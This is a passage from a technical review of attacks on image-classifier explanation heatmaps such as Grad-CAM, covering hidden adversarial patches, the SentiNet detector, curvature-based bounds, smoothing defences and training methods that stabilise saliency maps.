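When an alteration covers the whole picture, it is hard to know what the heatmap should show. The altered picture might contain stronger evidence for the label in a new place, in which case the heatmap should move. Subramanya and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only a small square in one corner, so whatever changed the label had to be inside that square.

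Each patch was a 64 × 64 pixel square in a 224 × 224 picture, or 8.2% of the area. The main experiment used all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures and a 19-layer VGG network, with a wrong label chosen at random for each picture. It compared ordinary adversarial patches with patches also designed to stay out of the Grad-CAM heatmap. The score was the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell on the patch. A uniformly bright heatmap would score 8.2%.

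| Network | Patch | Pictures that got the chosen label | Share of Grad-CAM brightness on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | ordinary | 99.98% | 76.26% |
| VGG-19 | hidden | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | ordinary | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | hidden | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | hidden | 93.6% | 5.3% |

(The ResNet and DenseNet figures come from 5,000 pictures, with the patch in a different corner.)

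Grad-CAM highlighted the ordinary patches so clearly that someone looking at the heatmap would have found them at once. The hidden patches were no brighter on the heatmap than an average part of the picture. When the patches were hidden, about a fifth of the attacks on VGG-19 no longer produced the chosen label. But hiding the patches barely affected attacks that only needed some wrong label. About 0.05% of pictures kept their original label with either kind of patch, while hiding the patch reduced its share of the heatmap's brightness from 50.87% to 2.61%.

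A suspicious person might look for an unusually dark corner in the heatmap, so Subramanya and colleagues made patches that gave a more even one. These patches received 15% of the heatmap's brightness and still produced the chosen label in 83.5% of pictures.

They also tested GAIN, a version of VGG-19 trained with hand-drawn outlines of objects so that its heatmaps would fit the objects better. Hidden patches succeeded about 94% of the time, as often as ordinary ones, but held 3.2% of the heatmap's brightness, compared with 37.9% for ordinary patches. The extra training therefore did not make the heatmaps reliable under attack.

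Grad-CAM can miss the patch that changed a classifier's label even when the patch wasn't designed to deceive Grad-CAM. In an experiment on GAIN, Subramanya and colleagues made one such patch for each of 20 classes, and each patch worked on many pictures. Most were bright on the heatmap, but the patch for "bus" received 0.0% of the brightness and the one for "potted plant" 1.1%, although they changed the label in 93% and 99% of pictures.

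### Whether features elsewhere excuse the heatmap

A defender of Grad-CAM could reply that the heatmap was right. Deep in a network, each activation vector depends on a large part of the picture, so vectors far from the corner can also respond to the patch. Suppose the patch adds 1 to the logit through the activation vector at its own location and 9 through vectors elsewhere. Then a heatmap with 10% of its brightness in the corner correctly describes the feature maps, even though removing the patch would lower the logit by 10.

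The results for the ResNet and the DenseNet support this reply. On networks like these, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is exact, apart from the negative values it drops. If Subramanya and colleagues used that layer, as is usual, averaging the gradients can't have hidden the patch, so the evidence must have been in activation vectors at other locations.

Occlusion maps are another check because they are made by covering pixels and don't depend on positions in a feature map. If the reply is right, they should still reveal the patch. On GAIN, 80.44% of their brightness fell on ordinary patches and 31.59% on patches designed to hide from Grad-CAM. The latter is nearly four times the share in a uniform heatmap, whereas Grad-CAM's share for the hidden patches was less than half the uniform share. Occlusion therefore revealed some of what Grad-CAM missed.

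But two-thirds of the brightness on the occlusion maps was still outside the patch. The small size of the covering box may be part of the reason. Subramanya and colleagues describe the method with an 11 × 11 pixel box, which would cover only 3% of the patch at a time, and the remaining 97% might be enough to keep the label. Covering the dog could also lower the "soccer ball" score if the patch works partly by changing how the network responds to the dog.

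Subramanya and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should highlight the patch. They are right if the question is why the label changed. Integrated Gradients would attribute that change entirely to the patch if the unaltered photograph were its baseline, because only the pixels in the patch would differ. But someone who receives a suspicious picture doesn't have the unaltered photograph.

The reply therefore justifies using Grad-CAM to describe the last feature maps, but not to find the pixels responsible for a prediction, which is what most people who lay a heatmap over a photograph want to do.

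### SentiNet, a detector built on Grad-CAM

Chou and colleagues' SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to look for adversarial patches. It first marks the region that most supports the predicted class and removes parts that also support other likely classes. It then pastes what remains onto 100 ordinary pictures. A patch that works on any picture will usually change their labels, while a piece of an ordinary object usually won't.

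A large pasted region could change the labels just by covering the objects, so SentiNet also pastes random noise in the same shape and measures the network's confidence. It compares the results with those from ordinary pictures and flags anything unusual, so it needs no examples of attacks.

| Network | Attack | Attacks detected | Ordinary pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | planted trigger | 99.2% | 99.8% |
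| Road signs | planted trigger | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet | adversarial patch | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet | printed patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Chou and colleagues report detecting 96.22% of attacks and accepting 95.36% of ordinary pictures, on average. These averages leave out the printed patch and count the face network twice, once for each of two kinds of noise. A detector with these rates would raise many false alarms wherever attacks are rare. Among 10,000 pictures of which 10 were adversarial, it would catch nine or ten of the attacks and wrongly flag about 460 ordinary pictures.

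The road-sign result was probably worse because Grad-CAM's heatmap was coarser on that network, so the regions included parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger.

SentiNet uses the heatmap sensibly because it bases its decision on an experiment, not on how the heatmap looks. If Grad-CAM marks a harmless region, the pasting test will usually show that the region is harmless. But the test can't catch a patch that the heatmap misses, and a determined attacker may be able to evade checks of this kind. Chou and colleagues add that SentiNet may struggle with patches that work on only one picture or consist of separate pieces, and with very large objects. It takes about 2.5 seconds per picture, which they consider acceptable for recognising faces but possibly too slow for driving.

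### Activations that an atlas never sampled

An activation atlas is even less suited to detecting an attack, because it covers only activations from the pictures in its sample. Carter and colleagues could find the baseball feature in their atlas because ImageNet contains baseballs. An adversarial picture can produce combinations of activations that no photograph in the sample produced, and the atlas has no cell for them.

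Adding the new vectors to the map afterwards could be misleading. UMAP places even a very unusual vector beside its closest neighbours, and the usual settings ignore a vector's length. Suppose photographs of fur produce vectors close to (10, 1), and an adversarial picture produces (100, 10). The new vector would land among the fur, although the network is responding ten times as strongly as it does to real fur.

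The attack might instead produce activations that closely match those from real airliners, at least in the later layers. They would fall in an ordinary "airliner" cell, and the atlas would not show that the photograph was of a cat and a dog.

Including adversarial pictures in the original sample would help only with the kinds of attack someone had thought to include. If there were only a few such pictures, averaging would hide them. Even a cell made entirely from adversarial pictures might look harmless, because feature visualisation suppresses fine patterns like those adversarial inputs seem to use. The synthetic picture could show a natural-looking wing when faint noise had caused the activations.

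## Why small input changes move an explanation, and what limits the effect

An attack can move a heatmap without changing the label because a network's gradient can change sharply while its output stays the same. A score that depends on only two pixels is enough to show this:

$$S(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

At (1.00, 0.99) the score is 1.00 and only the first pixel affects it, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Each pixel changed by 0.01, and all the importance moved from the first pixel to the second.

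The gradient jumps because the function has a kink where the two pixels are equal. Neural networks get their kinks mainly from ReLU, and this score is itself $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharply softplus bends, and for large values softplus is almost identical to ReLU. If softplus with $\beta = 1$ replaces ReLU in the example, the first pixel's share of the gradient moves only from about 0.5025 to 0.4975. With $\beta = 100$, it moves from 0.73 to 0.27.

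### Curvature and the number of pixels

The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly each pixel's derivative changes as each pixel changes. If $H$ is the Hessian and $\delta$ a small change to the image, then

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient map is the same for every image and nobody can manipulate it by changing the input. In the smoothed example with $\beta = 1$, the Hessian's entries are about 0.25 and −0.25. Changing the pixels by −0.01 and 0.01 therefore lowers the first pixel's derivative by 0.005, which matches the shift from 0.5025 to 0.4975.

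The approximation fails at kinks. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a logit changes only by jumping at these points, so the Hessian is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attacker. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both avoided this problem by using softplus in place of ReLU to compute their alterations, then testing the altered images on the original network.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that large images are easier to manipulate. They use the simplest nonlinear model, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels and bends the result. The relative change in each pixel's derivative is

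$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Suppose an attacker changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Then $w \cdot \delta$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and its $d$ entries all have the same absolute value, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$. This is about 55 for a colour image 32 pixels on a side and 388 for one 224 pixels on a side, so the same $\varepsilon$ has about seven times the effect on the larger image. The attacks worked less well on the small CIFAR-10 images than on ImageNet, although the networks were also different.

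This model can't explain why a heatmap moves, because its gradient is always $w$ multiplied by some number. Every pixel's importance changes by the same factor, so rescaling the heatmap removes the change. A network needs at least two units with different weights to move importance from one place to another, as with the two pixels in the maximum.

The simple model also can't explain why the label survives, because the alteration that changes its gradient most is the one that changes its score most. In larger networks the two directions differ. Ghorbani and colleagues compared them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal, meaning at right angles. An attacker can then change the explanation a lot while hardly affecting the prediction. (This may not require anything special about the network, since two random directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions are also nearly at right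 angles.)

### A bound on how far the gradient can turn

Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric version of the argument. The images that produce the same output for the winning class as the original form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient of that output is always at right angles to the surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction.

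Their theorem concerns the direction of the gradient, $n(x) = \nabla S(x) / \|\nabla S(x)\|$, because its length makes no difference to a rescaled heatmap. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the shortest distance between the images along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature nearby, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the network uses softplus with sharpness $\beta$, that the gradient's length stays above some positive number in the neighbourhood, and that the nearby part of the surface is in one piece.

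In the smoothed two-pixel example, the surface is a curve whose largest curvature is about $0.71\beta$, and the two points are about 0.014 apart.

| Sharpness | Largest possible change, by the theorem | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| ReLU (infinite) | no limit | 1.41 |

If the surface is folded, the distance along it between two images can be much longer than the straight line between them. Images that look identical can then have very different heatmaps without violating the bound.

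By the theorem, lowering $\beta$ lowers the limit, but a useful limit for a real network would be hard to get this way. The proof bounds the curvature using the product of the weight sizes across all layers, which can be enormous in a deep network. The theorem also covers only gradient maps, so it gives no guarantee for Grad-CAM.

### Smoothing the explanation

The theorem suggests a simple defence, which Dombrowski and colleagues call $\beta$-smoothing. The original network still makes the prediction, but the heatmap comes from a copy in which softplus with parameter $\beta$ replaces ReLU. They found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. On manipulated images, lowering $\beta$ restored the original heatmap for all six methods they had attacked, including those the theorem doesn't cover.

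An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap instead. In 100 such attacks on gradient maps and relevance propagation, the resulting heatmaps matched the attacker's chosen heatmap much less closely than without smoothing.

SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of an image, protected the heatmaps about as well. In the two-pixel example, suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1. The first pixel is then larger in 50.3% of copies at the first point and 49.7% at the second, so its average derivative barely changes. With only 50 copies, however, chance alone would shift the result by about 7 percentage points.

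Dombrowski and colleagues prove that β-smoothing and SmoothGrad are equivalent for a one-layer network if SmoothGrad's noise has a suitable distribution, with wider noise corresponding to a smaller $\beta$. For deeper networks, they report only that the heatmaps look alike. β-smoothing takes much less computation because it needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

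Both defences explain a function that differs from the network's. At (1, 0), the second pixel has no effect on the maximum, but softplus with $\beta = 1$ gives it 27% of the gradient. The difference can be large in a real network. When Dombrowski and colleagues prepared their attacks, they started most networks at $\beta = 10$ but had to start a DenseNet at 30, because at smaller values its softplus heatmap no longer resembled its ReLU heatmap. For smoothing, they recommend a value far below 30.

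*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Replacing ReLU with softplus in a trained ResNet-50 made its gradient maps almost impossible to manipulate, but its accuracy on ten classes fell from 77% to 10%, the same as guessing. With β-smoothing, the predictions would still come from the accurate original network, but the heatmap could come from a copy that classifies no better than chance.

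### Whether the network or the method is at fault

According to Ghorbani and colleagues, a gradient map that changes under attack accurately reflects a fragile network. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that if a robustness score mostly reflects the network, it can't show which explanation method is better.

They object that the usual scores treat two images as similar if they look alike or have similar pixel values, even if the network's outputs for them are quite different. In one of their examples, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies. The heatmaps for the misclassified copies should change. Some scores require the predicted class to stay the same, but they still don't account for changes in how strongly the network predicts it.

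Their own score, Output Similarity-based Robustness, counts an image $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if the logit of the predicted class differs by at most $\delta$ and the pixels differ by at most $\rho$. If $\phi$ is the heatmap, the score is the average change over such images:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\|$$

Kiourti and colleagues find images similar to each test picture by training a separate image generator on about 1,500 copies of it. This takes 46 seconds for a small photograph and about 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

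Kiourti and colleagues then trained a good and a bad network on each of three datasets. For CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An existing score ranked Integrated Gradients as the least robust method on the good CIFAR-10 network but the fourth most robust on the bad one. The new score ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for all three datasets. They conclude that the new score measures the methods instead of the networks. They didn't test Grad-CAM.

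A consistent ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. The formula compares raw attributions, so a method whose numbers are ten times as large as another's gets a score ten times as bad, even if their heatmaps are identical after rescaling. Such differences in scale could produce the same ranking on every network. The limit on output changes is also loose. In the examples shown, $\delta$ is 5, and lowering one logit by 5 while the others stay the same reduces the odds of that class by a factor of about 150.

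The objection about outputs is weak against the deliberate attacks. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images in ways that typically changed the network's outputs by only about 0.001 but completely changed the heatmaps. A good average over generated images doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one image.

The two-pixel example suggests that the fault doesn't lie only with the network. Here the function is fixed, and only the method changes.

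| Method | First pixel's share at (1.00, 0.99) | First pixel's share at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 1 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| Shapley value, black baseline | 0.505 | 0.495 |

The Shapley value is stable without smoothing because it also takes into account the output when only one pixel is black. Integrated Gradients uses the same baseline but darkens both pixels together, so the first pixel stays slightly brighter throughout and gets all the credit. Choosing a different explanation method is therefore a possible remedy, as is making the network less fragile.

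### Training networks whose heatmaps are harder to move

Smoothing changes the heatmap after training. A developer can instead train the network itself to have more stable heatmaps.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, focus on the brightest pixels, because those are the ones people look at. If pixel $i$ is only slightly more important than pixel $j$, a small change can swap them even in a fairly smooth network. Write $h_{ij}$ for the gap in importance, $H_i$ for the row of the Hessian that belongs to pixel $i$, and $\varepsilon$ for the size of the alteration. The average gap on the way from the original image to the altered one, $\Theta_{ij}$, then satisfies

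$$\Theta_{ij} \ge h_{ij} - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i - H_j\|$$

If the gap is 0.2, the alteration has size 1 and the rows differ by 0.3, the average gap is at least 0.05. The training method R2ET therefore rewards wide gaps between the top pixels and the rest and penalises curvature. It avoids the main computational burden of adversarial training, which is searching for a damaging alteration of every training picture at every step.

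The table shows the percentage of the 50 brightest pixels that stayed in the top 50 during an attack on their ranking. The R2ET results come from a faster version of the method that compares fewer pairs of pixels. The MNIST network compares two digits instead of naming one.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial training, quick version | 56.0% | 61.6% |
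| Curvature penalty only | 85.2% | 77.1% |
| Wider gaps only | 81.6% | 77.7% |
| Both (R2ET) | 85.3% | 78.0% |

On these images, adding the gaps to curvature reduction gained less than one percentage point, although Chen and colleagues argue that reducing curvature alone isn't enough. The gaps helped more on some datasets of other kinds, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that R2ET doesn't always perform best. The "provable" in the title refers to a bound on an average, so two pixels could still swap places somewhere along the way, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the top 50 pixels of any particular picture will stay the same.

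A later method, EGAT, attacks each training picture and penalises the network if its output or its Grad-CAM heatmap changes (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*). On four collections of everyday photographs, a ResNet-50 trained this way classified an average of 63% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 16% for an ordinary network and 26% for the best competing method. The paper reports that training took only 16% longer.

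These figures measure how stable the label is. The only evidence that the heatmaps are stable comes from three example photographs, and the attacks on those photographs targeted the label. These experiments therefore don't show that EGAT resists an attack aimed at its heatmap.

EGAT also pushes the heatmap towards a guide that is supposed to mark the meaningful parts of the picture. To avoid needing human labels, it uses a greyscale copy of the picture as the guide. For a black dog on a white floor, this would push the heatmap onto the floor. Like the output of an edge detector, the greyscale copy depends on neither the class nor the classifier. With guides drawn by people instead, the network did better on photographs from other collections.

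Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a developer may not need an extra penalty. Training adjusts the weights in steps, and the learning rate sets their size. If the rate is large, training can't settle where the error rises steeply around the chosen weights, because each step would overshoot. For a simple bowl-shaped error, the curvature can be at most 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 at a rate of 0.1 and 4 at a rate of 0.5.

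That is curvature with respect to the weights, while a heatmap depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that reducing one also reduces the other, assuming that training has nearly converged, that the error function is smooth, and that a ratio involving the activations and weights in each layer doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the last assumption only on a three-layer network trained on MNIST.

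Their experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured the largest change in direction they could cause in a gradient map, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal).

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 change | Vision transformer accuracy | Vision transformer change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
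| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

For the ResNet, the large learning rate reduced the change from about 36 degrees to 6. It took no longer than ordinary training, whereas the penalty on input gradients made training about four times slower. Sensitivity was highly correlated across the explanation methods tested, which included Grad-CAM.

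The benefit may be smaller in practice. The "ordinary" networks were trained at a low learning rate because some of the competing methods failed at higher rates. The large rate also improved accuracy by six points on both networks, so a developer who had tuned the rate for accuracy might already have most of the benefit. The classifiers in the experiments were small-scale and trained from scratch, and it isn't clear that the result carries over to the full ImageNet or to large pretrained models. Using the large rate in every layer of the vision transformer made training unstable, so the final classification layer needed a rate ten times smaller.

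### Why attention maps can get worse

The same remedy often fails for heatmaps made from a transformer's attention weights. Softmax makes the weights in each attention row add up to 1, so an attacker who raises one has to lower others. How far the weights can move depends on how concentrated they can get. If a token attends to two patches and can put all its weight on either one, an attack can move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If neither weight can exceed 0.6, the largest move is from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28.

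Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how concentrated attention is by its entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. They prove that the lower the entropy a layer can reach, the easier its attention maps are to manipulate. A large learning rate enlarges the weights that produce the attention, which lets it become more concentrated. A large learning rate can therefore make an attention map less stable, even though it stabilises a gradient map.

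To check that softmax was responsible, they replaced it with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1. The large learning rate then stabilised the attention maps too, but the result depended heavily on the activation function. Applying this change to a pretrained transformer requires retraining it. Evening out the attention with a setting called temperature would also make the maps more stable, but they would then show little about which patches matter.

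### Whether a stable heatmap is a faithful one

Too much smoothing makes a heatmap hard to manipulate but uninformative, because it becomes nearly the same for every picture. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope of softplus approaches 1/2 everywhere. A network made only of convolutions, fully connected layers and softplus then behaves like a linear model, with the same gradient for every image. Dombrowski and colleagues found that well before that point, gradient maps look more like those of Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation. Guided Backpropagation is also too stable, since its heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

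Kiourti and colleagues found signs of a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether the fall in the score matched the total attribution of those pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method, ahead of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, but it was the least faithful.

Part of this trade-off may come from the test. Removing pixels reveals their contributions, which Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are meant to estimate. SmoothGrad averages sensitivities, so it would do badly on this test even if its averages were perfect. A fairer comparison would be to apply the same smoothing to Integrated Gradients and measure how much faithfulness it loses.

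The EGAT paper warns that a very stable heatmap can still point to a misleading region, and its two tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results. On wildlife photographs from one camera, removing the highlighted region lowered the probability of the right class by 58 points with EGAT and 43 with ordinary training, which suggests that EGAT's heatmaps are more faithful. But keeping only the highlighted region lowered the probability by 52 points with EGAT and 15 with ordinary training, which suggests the opposite. Without the greyscale guide, the network resisted attacks just as well, but removing the highlighted region lowered the probability by only 38 points.

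Stability can be harmful when an attack succeeds, because a faithful heatmap for the new label may have to differ from the old one. During training, EGAT penalises any change in the heatmap, whether or not the attack has changed the network's label. This does no harm if the label stays correct, but on seven of the eight datasets in the paper, the trained network still misclassified 44% to 58% of the attacked images. A heatmap that stayed on the real object in those images could make the wrong label look justified.
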